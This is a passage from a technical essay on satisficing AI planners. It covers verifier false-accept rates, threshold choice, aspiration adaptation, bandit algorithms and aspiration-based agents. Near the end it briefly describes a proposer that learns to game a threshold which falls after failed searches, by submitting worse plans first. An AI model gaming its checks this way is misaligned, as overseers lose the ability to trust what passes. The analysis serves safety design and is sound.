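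The benefit of testing is therefore the precision minus the success rate, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had language models judge solutions to math, logic and knowledge questions, and found that verifier gain predicted how much accuracy improved when a model retried until the judge accepted, up to ten attempts. Models gained least from judging their own solutions. Stronger models were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or a closely related model had written it. A planner may thus have a much higher $f$ when it checks its own plans than when it checks another planner's.

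A sound proof checker is a special case, because it never accepts an invalid proof. Its $f$ is zero if "correct" means "satisfies the formal specification". If "correct" means what the users want, $f$ is the share of bad plans that provably satisfy the specification because of a gap in it or an error in the world model. Suppose 1% of plans are good, the system finds proofs for half of them, and it also finds proofs for one bad plan in a thousand. Precision is then about 83%, although every proof is valid. Rechecking the proofs or searching longer wouldn't raise it.

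### Why later passes are worth less

The formula treats all tasks as equally hard. When tasks differ in difficulty, precision falls as the tries go on. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this with two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each task comes with the original benchmark's tests, which served as the acceptance test, and a much more thorough hidden set. A program counted as correct only if it passed both. One incorrect program that was accepted was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

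Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, such a large share of the passing programs were wrong that even unlimited tries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time. The wrong programs also tended to be worse in other ways, such as ignoring instructions about naming and comments.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many tries a user should allow. For each HumanEval task, they generated 200 programs per model, went through them until one passed or they reached the limit, and repeated this 1,000 times with the order shuffled. A correct program earned 1 point, a false accept lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program scored 0. When a false accept lost 4 points, the best limit was at most 5 tries for all four models they plotted. They treated computing as free,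 so the limit came entirely from the risk of false accepts. When the penalty was large enough, the best limit was zero.

Their explanation is that models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so a task that is still unsolved is probably hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the programs that pass the test are wrong. A simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B illustrates this, using rates Stroebl and colleagues measured on HumanEval+. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The test passes every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

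| Try | Chance that the task is easy | Precision of a pass on this try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |

If a false accept costs $C$ times what a correct plan earns, accepting a plan with precision $q$ is worth $q - C(1-q)$. This is positive only if

$$q > \frac{C}{1+C}.$$

With equal stakes, the break-even precision is 50%, so the user should allow two tries. At $C = 4$, it is 80%, so the user should allow only one.

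The best limit varies a lot between models. For the Code Llama models, false accepts became more common only gradually, so the best limit was much higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They used human-written tests and left open how tests written by a language model would compare.

### SPLIT: measuring the test before relying on it

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turned these limits into a planning method called SPLIT. It estimates the three rates from a small set of labelled attempts, then decides how many plans to generate, which models should generate them and how strictly to test them. At its center is an exact formula for a system that generates a batch of plans and picks one of the passing plans at random. If model $m$ contributes $n_m$ plans, each has probability $a_m$ of being correct and passing, and probability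 $s_m$ of passing at all, the chance of ending up with a correct plan is

$$\int_0^1 \Big(\prod_j (1-us_j)^{n_j}\Big)\Big(\sum_m \frac{n_m a_m}{1-us_m}\Big)\,du.$$

The proof treats choosing from the batch as satisficing by giving every plan a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Picking a random passing plan is then the same as taking the first passing plan to arrive. If that plan arrives at time $u$, every other plan must either fail or arrive later, which has probability $1-us_m$ for a plan from model $m$. The product in the formula covers every plan, so dividing by $1-us_m$ removes the chosen plan's factor. With a single model, the integral reduces to the formula for $N$ tries above. SPLIT then averages over tasks of different difficulty and allows for models that fail on the same tasks.

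Iyengar tested the method on public data from math, science, coding and software-engineering benchmarks. On held-out tasks, SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

The study also measured $f$ directly and found that it rises with the strength of the model. On HumanEval+, 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and $f$ was 0.97. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which concerned the share of passing programs that are wrong, because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes even though they are harder to catch. If the weak model solved 10% of tasks and the strong one 87%, with $\tau = 1$,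 those values of $f$ would give precisions of 88% and 96%.

The strong model's advantage disappears on a task that neither model can solve. With the same values of $f$, ten tries would end in a false accept 14% of the time for the weak model and 98% of the time for the strong one. These figures are only illustrative, since $f$ varies between tasks, but they suggest that a better proposer is more likely to have a wrong plan accepted when it can't solve the task.

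For tests that produce a score, Iyengar traced the rise in $f$ to the threshold, using 19 reward models and answers to math problems from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers, right and wrong, scored higher, so the old threshold had become more lenient. A designer who upgrades the proposer should therefore reset the threshold, even if the test itself hasn't changed, though this isn't possible with unit tests that only pass or fail.

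Asking several judges may not help either, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In data with eight language-model judges, at least six accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems. A majority vote of $k$ judgments changes the true-accept rate from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$ and the false-accept rate from $f_1$ to $f_k$, and on a given task it lowers precision exactly when

$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{\tau_k}{\tau_1}.$$

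Taking a vote of nine judgments instead of relying on one increased acceptance of wrong math answers by 5.2% and of correct ones by 2.6%. Precision fell on 61% of the math problems but hardly changed on average. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised average precision from 57% to 64%.

### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold of a scored test lowers both $\tau$ and $f$, so it improves precision only if $f$ falls by the larger factor. Which one does depends on the plans that only just pass. Let $g_c$ and $g_w$ be the densities of the scores of correct and wrong plans. Raising the threshold slightly above $t$ improves precision exactly when

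$$\frac{g_c(t)}{g_w(t)} < \frac{\tau(t)}{f(t)},$$

which means that a plan scoring exactly $t$ is less likely to be correct than the average accepted plan. If higher scores always make a plan more likely to be correct, this holds everywhere and a stricter threshold is always more precise. As the threshold nears the maximum score, the average precision of everything above it gives way to the precision at the very top of the range. Depending on which plans score highest, that can be higher or lower.

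Consider 1,000 invented plans, of which 100 are correct:

| Score | Correct plans | Wrong plans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 10 | 850 |
| 6 to 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 to 9 | 48 | 5 |
| Above 9 | 2 | 5 |

With a threshold of 6, 90 correct and 50 wrong plans pass, for a precision of 64%. A threshold of 8 raises precision to 83%. A threshold of 9 lowers it to 29%, even though $f$ is smaller than at either of the other thresholds, because it rejects almost all the correct plans but still accepts five wrong ones, half of those that scored above 8. Those five might score highly because of a flaw in the scoring that doesn't raise the scores of correct plans.

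A satisficer can also overoptimize a flawed score, as Goodhart's law describes. With a threshold of 9, it rejects every plan outside the flawed region and so ends up in the same place as a maximizer looking for the highest score. It takes about 143 tries on average to accept a plan, compared with 17 at a threshold of 8.

Iyengar proved the corresponding result for a system that picks the highest-scoring of $N$ plans. As $N$ grows, its success rate approaches the precision at the top of the score range. Weaver combines many weaker judges, and picking the answer it scored highest got 86–93% of the math problems right, compared with about 81% for selection by single judges. On GPQA, it got about 43% right, compared with 46–49% for a single judgment. The two methods used different scores, so these results don't isolate the effect of picking the highest-scoring answer, but they do show that a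 scorer that works well on one subject can work poorly on another.

AUROC, the usual summary of a scorer's quality, can hide the problem. It is the probability that a random correct plan outscores a random wrong one, and it is 0.93 for the invented plans. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for its verifier, based on 105,840 answers. The scores of wrong answers were spread widely rather than bunched near the top, which is more reassuring than the AUROC itself. A designer who plans to set a strict threshold needs to look at the plans that would pass it.

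### Four ways to choose a threshold

The threshold can be set by comparing the points lost on a false accept with the points earned by a correct plan. Let $C$ be the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the system has only one try, it should accept a plan whenever the chance that it is correct exceeds $C/(1+C)$. If it has more tries, the threshold should be higher because a better plan may follow, which is also why a reservation value rises. Suppose that a false accept loses half of what a correct plan earns. With one try, the invented plans earn an average of 0.065 points at a threshold of 6 and 0.045 at a threshold of 8, so 6 is better. With unlimited free tries, the averages are 0.46 and 0.75, so 8 is better.

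Iyengar saw the same pattern with an AI agent that fixed software bugs and a language model that scored its patches. With one attempt per bug, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches with nothing to replace them. SPLIT set no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. In these figures, a wrong patch counts as no worse than no patch. If wrong patches do damage, a threshold can be worthwhile even for a single attempt.

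**From the ROC curve.** The ROC curve plots $\tau$ against $f$ for every possible threshold. A popular rule is to choose the point where Youden's index, $\tau - f$, is highest. For the invented plans, the index is 0.84 at a threshold of 6 and 0.49 at 8, so the rule selects 6, where precision is 19 points lower than at 8. The rule leaves out $p$, so it gives a 1% change in $f$ the same weight as a 1% change in $\tau$, although there are nine times as many wrong plans as correct ones. Precision is highest at the point where a line drawn from the origin to the curve is steepest, because the line's slope is $\tau/f$. With one try and known costs, the best point is where the slope of the curve equals $C(1-p)/p$.

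Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyzed accepting the first plan that passes in these terms. It takes $1/s$ tries on average. Compared with a system that always returns a correct plan, it loses

$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p}{s}(\tau - f)\right),$$

which simplifies to 1 minus the precision. Youden's index appears in this expression, but so does $s$, which also changes with the threshold, so the highest index doesn't guarantee the smallest loss. Mukherjee and colleagues also consider a designer who limits how far the output may depart from the proposer's usual distribution, much as a cap on selection bits would. A satisficer breaks that limit if passes are rare enough. Their alternative keeps within it by sometimes accepting a plan that failed the test, which may suit a designer who trusts the proposer more than the scorer.

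A designer can also set the threshold from calibration data, by running the test on plans whose quality is already known and choosing a threshold that meets a target. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* for mathematical proofs that human experts will check afterwards. Correct proofs of hard problems are rare and losing one is a serious setback, so they cap the share of correct proofs that the test rejects, at a level such as 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. The experts read 1/precision proofs on average for each correct one they find. For the test at the start of this section, that is 1.5 proofs on the easier task and 6.5 on the harder one.

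Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, Nie and colleagues changed the test. They had a model propose specific errors in a proof and then check whether each was real and serious, instead of asking it whether the whole proof was correct. With the cap at 5%, the new test rejected 70% of wrong solutions to a set of competition problems, compared with 38% for simple voting. Training the checker raised this to 90%.

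How reliably a threshold meets its error targets depends on the sample used to set it. If five of 100 known correct plans fall below the threshold, the true rate of false rejections could be from about 2% to 11%. To show with 95% confidence that a test passes fewer than one wrong plan in a thousand, it must be run on about 3,000 wrong plans and reject them all. The sample should also come from the current proposer, because the same threshold can be lenient for one model and strict for another.

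A system that acts without human review needs to cap false accepts instead, and with a weak scorer this means rejecting most correct answers. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) set thresholds for several reward models so that they accepted 1% of wrong answers to hard math and science problems, and the models then accepted only 2–15% of correct answers. On the science problems, with two tries per problem on average, one reward model accepted a correct answer to 0.5% of the problems and a wrong answer to 1.6%, or about three wrong answers for every correct one.

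*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to language models that have to meet several standards at once. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires secondary scores, such as harmlessness, to reach a minimum. As the model writes, SITAlign estimates how each possible next word would affect the final scores and makes words with better estimated scores more likely. The weight on harmlessness depends on how hard the minimum is to meet, and can be zero if the text would meet it anyway.

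To find a floor for harmlessness, the researchers collected responses from an ordinary language model and scored them with a reward model. They divided the scores, which ran from −36 to 0, into six equal ranges and had GPT-4 judge the responses in each. More than 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 were harmless, so the researchers used −12 as an example floor. With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of the leading earlier method, while still meeting the harmlessness floor.

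With a floor, the designer doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a little more harmlessness. But SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness above the floor, and the 90% figure describes responses that were not selected for helpfulness. If the harmful 10% includes answers that score as especially helpful, such as clear instructions for something dangerous, SITAlign will favor them. The floor also applies to the expected score, so individual responses can fall below it. If a single harmful response would be serious, the designer would also want to test each finished response and measure precision on SITAlign's own output.

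### Limiting the tries and abstaining

Whatever the threshold, a satisficer needs a limit on its attempts, because answers that pass on later attempts are less reliable. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorted math problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic check, and had human experts re-mark a sample of the passing answers. The experts found 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, 67% of accepted answers must be correct to break even, so the model should stop after two attempts. The study also had two language models re-mark the answers. They marked only 24% and 13% of the answers in the five-to-eight group as wrong, so a designer who trusted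 either model would have allowed all eight attempts.

Impossible tasks are the worst case because every acceptance is false. If the false-accept rate is $f$ per try, the chance of a false accept within $N$ tries is $1-(1-f)^N$, or roughly $Nf$ when that is small. At $f = 0.05$, sixteen tries produce a false accept 56% of the time. To keep the risk at or below 5%, the designer can allow five tries if $f$ is 1%, but only one if $f$ is 5%. Bae found this effect in simulations where many problems shared a budget averaging sixteen tries each. With a 5% false-accept rate, most of the problems the model could never solve left the queue with a wrong answer, so the system looked as if it had finished its work.

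The product $Nf$ is useful on solvable tasks too, because Iyengar proved that false accepts lower a system's success rate by at most $Nf$. A designer who keeps $Nf$ small can therefore almost ignore false accepts when planning the search, but still has to consider the damage each one does.

Another way to choose the limit is to plot accuracy against the number of tries and find where the curve flattens. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied such curves for systems that pick the highest-scoring answer. The best of 64 points on a curve may be a lucky fluctuation, so the margin of error has to hold for all 64 at once. For a benchmark of 100 questions and a margin of about three percentage points, a standard design needs 192,000 answers, while their method needed 79,133. In the data they examined, the typical curve was within three points of its best value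 after ten tries, so a low limit often sacrifices little accuracy.

When the system reaches its limit, it has to be able to return nothing. A design can easily lose this option by accident. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, a model that had failed the check ten times submitted its last attempt anyway. That makes sense on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, but a planner that did the same would act on a plan the check had rejected. Handing the task to a person, along with the rejected plans, preserves the information from those failures.

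The rule for abstaining may also have to change while the system is in use. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating several AI models, keeps estimating $\tau$ and $f$ because $f$ tends to rise as proposers discover what the test wrongly accepts. If the ratio $\tau/f$ drifts toward 1, the design gives that test less weight, brings in checkers that the proposers haven't encountered, and abstains more readily. At a ratio of 1, a plan that passes is no more likely to be correct than an untested one.

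## Thresholds that adjust to results, and targets with an upper limit

A satisficer that runs out of tries doesn't have to give up. It can lower its threshold and search again, which is what Simon expected people to do. Economists and psychologists call this aspiration adaptation. In its simplest form, the satisficer:

1. starts with a threshold $t_0$;
2. examines plans for a set time $\beta$ and accepts the first one that reaches the threshold;
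3. lowers the threshold by a fixed amount $\gamma$ if no plan reached it, and returns to step 2.

The waiting time $\beta$ affects how picky the satisficer is. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the threshold starts at 0.95. If the satisficer can examine ten plans before lowering the threshold, it accepts a plan at the original threshold 40% of the time. If a faster proposer supplies a hundred plans in the same period, this rises to 99%. Faster hardware will therefore make the satisficer pickier if the designer sets the waiting time in minutes. The designer could avoid this by setting it as a number of plans.

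### Used-car dealers

Sellers can follow the same procedure by treating the asking price as the threshold and lowering it if no one buys. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) tested whether German car dealers do this. For 15 months from December 2010, they tracked two BMW models on Autoscout, Europe's largest online market for used cars. They compared cars that matched on 27 advertised attributes, so that differences in price would mostly reflect the dealer rather than the car. The final sample had 628 dealers and 16,356 cars.

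For each dealer, they measured the starting price, the time until a price change and the size of the change. On average, dealers started 46% of the way up the price range for matching cars. Those who changed their prices waited 33 days and then took off 3.4%. Of all the price changes, 97% were reductions. A cluster analysis sorted the dealers by strategy:

| Strategy | Dealers | Share of cars | Average wait before a price cut |
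|---|---|---|---|
| Equal waits | 320 | 64% | 24 days |
| Shrinking waits | 171 | 31% | 47 days, then 40, then 37 |
| One fixed price | 117 | 3% | No cuts |
| Unclassified | 20 | 2% | Varied |

Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97% of the dealers used an aspiration-level rule. This figure includes the 117 who never changed a price. Only 78% of dealers visibly adapted, but they offered 95% of the cars. The rule also explains why, for 14% of the cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. This happens when one of the two has been on the lot longer and has already had a price cut.

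Dealers waited about 3% less for each additional competitor in their region, though the difference was smaller where more people lived. The proposed explanation is that dealers with more competitors can observe more prices, so they need less time to conclude that their own is too high. Fear of losing customers to a rival could produce the same pattern. In interviews with 55 dealers, however, searching for the best achievable price scored 2.9 out of 4 as a reason for holding prices steady, while most of the standard economic explanations scored 2 or less. Competition and the other measured variables explained only about 8% of the variation in dealers' waiting times.

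### Several goals at once

The German economist Reinhard Selten developed a version of aspiration adaptation for people who have several goals and no formula for trading one against another. He and Heinz Sauermann published it in German in 1962, and Selten presented it in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (1996).

Each goal has a scale of possible levels, such as 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of deliveries on time. Choosing one level from each scale gives a point on the aspiration grid. The person also has an order of urgency, which determines which goal to raise first, and a retreat variable, which is the goal to lower when the current levels can't all be reached together. Selten explained in a lecture that the person may start from the previous period's levels. If they aren't feasible, the person lowers the retreat variable step by step until they are. The person then tries to raise the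 goals again, starting with the most urgent, and stops when no further step up is feasible.

Suppose a delivery company wants to be punctual and to cut costs, and considers punctuality more urgent. These are its options:

| Deliveries on time | Largest feasible cost saving |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 95% | 5% |

The company starts by aiming for 90% punctuality and a 10% saving, but it can't achieve both. If it lowers the saving target to 5%, it can then raise the punctuality target to 95%, where it stops. If it lowers the punctuality target to 85% instead, it stops immediately because it can't raise either target. Changing the retreat variable therefore leads to a quite different result, even though the options and the order of urgency are the same.

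Selten called the theory non-optimizing, and the company has no overall score to optimize. But it keeps raising its goals until the next step is impossible, which leaves no slack in either goal. A planner that worked this way would be mild only if the scales for its goals stopped at modest levels.

### How adjustment becomes maximization

Artinger and Gigerenzer compare the dealers' rule to a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. A satisficer can lower its threshold in the same way over a fixed set of plans. If the threshold starts above every score and falls in small steps, and the satisficer re-examines all the plans at each step, the first plan to pass will have the highest score or one within a step of it. In the warehouse example, a satisficer that starts at 70% and lowers its threshold by ten points at a time selects P6, the stolen-electricity plan, when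 the threshold reaches 60%.

Raising the threshold after each success can have the same result. If the manager asks for more than 12%, the new lamps and the re-timed loading no longer qualify, and every remaining plan has substantial side effects. Raising the required saving from 10% to 30% leaves only P6, so the search order no longer matters.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, proved a more general result about thresholds that adjust to experience. They considered a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among a fixed number of options, traditionally called arms, without knowing how much each one pays on average. Their chooser rates each option $a$ by adding up how far its past results exceeded or fell short of the current threshold $H$:

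$$U(a) = \sum_{\text{past choices of } a} (\text{result} - H).$$

An untried option has a rating of zero. The chooser always takes the option with the highest rating, so it tries something new only when everything it has tried is below the threshold.

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 5 and option B always gives 8. If the threshold is 4 and the chooser tries A first, A's rating becomes positive and the chooser never tries B. If the threshold later rises to 6, A's rating turns negative, so the chooser switches to B and finds it satisfactory.

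The theorem requires the chooser to adjust its threshold in a way that is both "realistic" and "ambitious". A realistic chooser keeps moving the threshold toward the best average result so far. Ambition can take either of two forms:

- *A high start.* For any given set of options and any desired probability below 1, some starting threshold is high enough that, with at least that probability, the chooser takes the best option almost all the time in the long run.
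- *Repeated increases.* The chooser sets the threshold above the best average result by a fixed amount from time to time. It never stops doing this, but does it more and more rarely. It then takes the best option almost all the time in the long run, with probability 1, whatever the options pay and wherever the threshold started.

Both results assume that each option's payoffs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution with a finite mean and variance. The chooser must also be both realistic and ambitious. Without ambition, a realistic chooser may settle for a poor option forever, like the one that never tried B. If it is ambitious but not realistic, it finds all the options almost equally unsatisfactory and takes each about equally often.

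Repeated increases are the more worrying form for AI, because they guarantee optimal choice without anyone having to know what a high starting threshold would be. They are also easy to add by accident, since an instruction such as "every few months, try to beat your record" could be enough if the system faces the same problem each time. The theorem doesn't apply to one-off plans or establish how long the process takes. It implies that the chooser tries every option along the way, which is dangerous if one of them does irreversible damage.

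### A threshold between the best and the second-best

A fixed threshold can also turn satisficing into optimizing if it is in the right place. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, or RS. It applies to options that pay either 1 or 0, and rates option $i$ as

$$RS_i = n_i(E_i - R),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has chosen it, $E_i$ its average reward so far and $R$ the threshold. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rating in another form, since the number of results times their average distance from the threshold is the sum of the distances. The agent again takes the option with the highest rating.

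The agent explores when it is dissatisfied with its options and is cautious when it is satisfied. Suppose it has tried one option seven times, with an average reward of 0.4, and another twice, with an average of 0.6. (These are the paper's numbers, although two tries can't average 0.6.) With a threshold of 0.7, both options are unsatisfactory, with ratings of −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent tries the less familiar one again. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratings are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the familiar option even though its average is lower.

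If at least one option's true average is above the threshold, the agent eventually chooses only such options. So if the threshold lies between the true averages of the best and second-best options, the agent can settle only on the best. Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021), in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, describe such an agent as dissatisfied until it finds the best option.

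Such a threshold also makes learning faster. Regret is the total reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. Without prior knowledge of the rewards, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of choices made. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi argue that regret stays below a fixed limit when the threshold is halfway between the average rewards of the two best options. Their proof uses approximations, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the exact limit may be inaccurate, but simulations supported the result.

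To set this threshold on purpose, a designer would need to know roughly how good the best two options are. A company could more easily set it by accident. Minami and colleagues suggest that companies could enter their business goals directly as thresholds, and an ambitious company may well choose a goal that only one option can meet.

### Counting only shortfalls

Ordinary regret is an odd measure for a satisficer, because it penalizes an option that is good enough for not being the best. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, use satisficing regret instead. If $S$ is the threshold and $r_t$ the true average reward of the option chosen at step $t$, it is the expected value of

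$$\sum_t \max(S - r_t,\, 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.93, choosing an option that averages 0.8 adds 0.13 each time. Choosing one that averages 0.95 or 1 adds nothing.

Their algorithm, SELECT, works in rounds and relies on an existing learning algorithm that tries to maximize reward. Each round has three steps:

1. SELECT runs the learning algorithm for a while and picks one of its choices at random as a candidate.
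2. It uses the candidate a set number of times to collect data.
3. It keeps using the candidate as long as a cautious estimate of its average reward, called a lower confidence bound, is at or above the threshold. When the bound falls below the threshold, a new and longer round begins.

The second step prevents SELECT from rejecting good candidates too early. With little data, the lower confidence bound is far below the average, so even an excellent option would fail.

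When the best option exceeds the threshold by some margin $\Delta$, SELECT's total satisficing regret stays below a constant, however long it runs. With $K$ options, this constant is about $K/\Delta$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Similar guarantees hold for some problems with infinitely many options, where earlier methods failed because some options can be only just below the threshold. A small margin makes the problem harder for any algorithm, since in some two-option problems no algorithm can keep the regret below roughly $1/\Delta$.

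When no option reaches the threshold, SELECT keeps starting new rounds. Its ordinary regret grows no faster than that of the learning algorithm, apart from logarithmic factors, so it approaches the performance of a maximizer. This fallback makes sense for a shop that wants its shelves as full as possible, but for a designer who chose satisficing to avoid maximization, it has the same drawback as taking the best plan seen when none passes.

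The experiments confirm both parts of the guarantee. In one, four options had average rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. With a threshold of 0.93, SELECT's satisficing regret stopped growing. With an unreachable threshold of 1.5, its ordinary regret was about the same as that of Thompson sampling, the standard method it used as its learning algorithm. Only one option was above 0.93, so satisficing required finding the best option. In a second experiment, options covering about 42% of the range were good enough, and SELECT again did well. But SELECT takes its candidates from an algorithm designed to find high rewards, so it has no tendency to choose modest options even when many would pass.

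### Targets with an upper limit

All of these thresholds set a minimum but no maximum. Armstrong explored an agent with both, a "doubly bounded satisficer" that has to keep its expected utility between a lower bound $q$ and an upper bound $r$. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of that utility, because a maximizer might exceed the upper bound.

Its behavior is strange in other ways. In Armstrong's example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1, and its utility is the one it chooses. If the bounds are just above and below 1/2, it can choose by tossing a coin. If they are just above and below 2/3, it has to take the larger number nearly every time, so it acts like a maximizer. With bounds around 25/48 (Armstrong gave 19/48, an arithmetic error), it could take the larger number when both are above 1/2 and choose at random otherwise. No natural utility function would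 lead a maximizer to behave this way.

The agent may also avoid information. Suppose it wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 9 and 11, and a note in a sealed envelope records whether a machine will make 0 or 20, with equal probability. The expected number is 10 while the envelope is closed, but opening it would change that to 0 or 20, both outside the bounds. The agent might therefore refuse to open it, unless it can first rewrite itself to ignore the answer.

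The upper bound applies to an average, so the agent can still accept an absurd gamble, such as a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips. If it instead maximized the probability that the actual number falls within the bounds, it would count its paperclips over and over, like the capped maximizer.

### Keeping expected totals inside a set

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and several collaborators have developed upper and lower limits into a full planning method. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities and must keep their expected totals inside a given set. If the task is to buy ten oranges or apples for at most €1 each, the set contains every combination in which the fruit adds up to ten and the total cost is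 at most €10. Buying an eleventh orange would be a failure, because the agent is not meant to maximize any of these quantities.

The agent has a complete model of its environment, with a finite number of situations and known probabilities. It passes its target, or aspiration, from each step to the next. Suppose it aims for an expected total of 10 and has chosen an action that leads to situation A or B with equal probability. It can achieve an expected total from 0 to 10 in A and from 10 to 40 in B. Before it knows which situation it will reach, its feasible range is the average of these ranges, 5 to 25, and 10 is a quarter of the way up. It therefore sets its target a quarter of the way up each situation's range, at 2.5 in A and 17.5 in B, which average 10.

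If the target is an interval, such as 9 to 11, the agent shifts the whole interval in the same way, to 1.5–3.5 in A and 16.5–18.5 in B. If the shifted interval doesn't fit inside the feasible range, the agent shrinks it.

The agent also has considerable freedom in choosing its actions, and it can gain more by setting narrower targets for later steps, though this leaves it less freedom in those steps. Suppose it prefers a cautious action that leads to expected totals between 4 and 8, and the only alternative leads to totals between 12 and 20. It can still meet a target of 9 to 11 by choosing between them at random. If it keeps its interval at full width, it aims for 6–8 after the cautious action and 12–14 after the other, and must choose each with probability one half. If it shrinks the intervals to single points, 8 and 12, it can take the cautious action 75% of the time, for an expected total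 of 9.

With $d$ quantities, the agent uses $d+1$ reference policies, whose expected totals are the corners of a triangle when $d$ is two, or of the corresponding shape in more dimensions. Dima and colleagues proved that the agent meets any target that overlaps this shape, as long as its model is correct and it can never return to an earlier situation. They also proved that suitable reference policies exist for every achievable target. They could not prove how long it takes to find them, but in simulations the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and they conjecture that this holds more widely. With only one quantity, the reference policies are the maximizing and minimizing policies, so the agent has to work out how to maximize the quantity to plan, even if it never follows that policy.

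The proposal is to use the remaining freedom for safety. One criterion, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. If each action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about, so 1,024 possible futures score 10 bits and two score 1 bit. Other criteria favor behavior close to a trusted default policy, or a small variance in the totals, which would count against gambles like the ten million paperclips.

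Dima and colleagues advise against choosing the action that does best on these criteria, because that would be another form of optimization, with the same risk of unintended consequences. They suggest combining the criteria into a penalty and choosing an action at random, with lower probabilities for actions with higher penalties. The paper includes no test of how much harm this would prevent.

The team says aspirations may be a necessary ingredient of safe AI but are not a complete plan. An upper limit only helps if somebody sets it at a harmless level. One critic objected that an AI asked for only a few trillion paperclips could still come into deadly conflict with humanity. The team agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem and answered that the system should refuse such a task, perhaps after a human jury has reviewed its plans.

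### Lowering a safety threshold

Lowering the threshold after a failed search is reasonable when the threshold is only a hoped-for result, like a car dealer's asking price. It is dangerous when the threshold includes a safety requirement, because the system relaxes that requirement on the tasks for which it couldn't find a safe plan.

Suppose a planner may accept only plans with at most a 0.1% risk of serious damage. On nine tasks out of ten, it finds a plan with exactly that risk. On the tenth, even the safest plan has a risk of 5%. If the planner abandons such tasks, the average risk is 0.09% per task. If it relaxes the limit until some plan passes, the average rises to 0.59%, and 85% of the total risk comes from the tasks where it relaxed the limit.

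A proposer can also exploit a threshold that falls on a schedule. A customer who knows that a dealer cuts prices every 24 days can wait for the next cut. Similarly, a proposer that learns that failed searches lower the standard could get a plan accepted by submitting worse ones first. Training that rewards acceptance could favor this habit even without deliberate deception.

The danger is harder to see when one score combines safety with performance. If the warehouse planner scores plans by saving minus side effects, a threshold of 20 rejects all six plans. Lowering the threshold to 10 makes the planner accept P6, which scores 10 because it has a saving of 60 and side effects of 50. The harmless thermostat schedule scores 6 and is still rejected.

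A safer design keeps safety thresholds separate from performance thresholds and adjusts only the performance ones. In Selten's terms, safety must never be the retreat variable. Dima and colleagues' method can express a safety requirement directly, by setting a maximum probability for an undesired event. Because the agent has a complete model, it can also work out in advance whether any policy meets all the requirements. A general-purpose planner usually can't, so a failed search doesn't show whether the task is impossible or the planner just didn't search enough.

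If the safety limit is fixed, the planner will sometimes find no plan that meets it, and users may be tempted to relax the limit themselves.

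## Searching the mildest plans first

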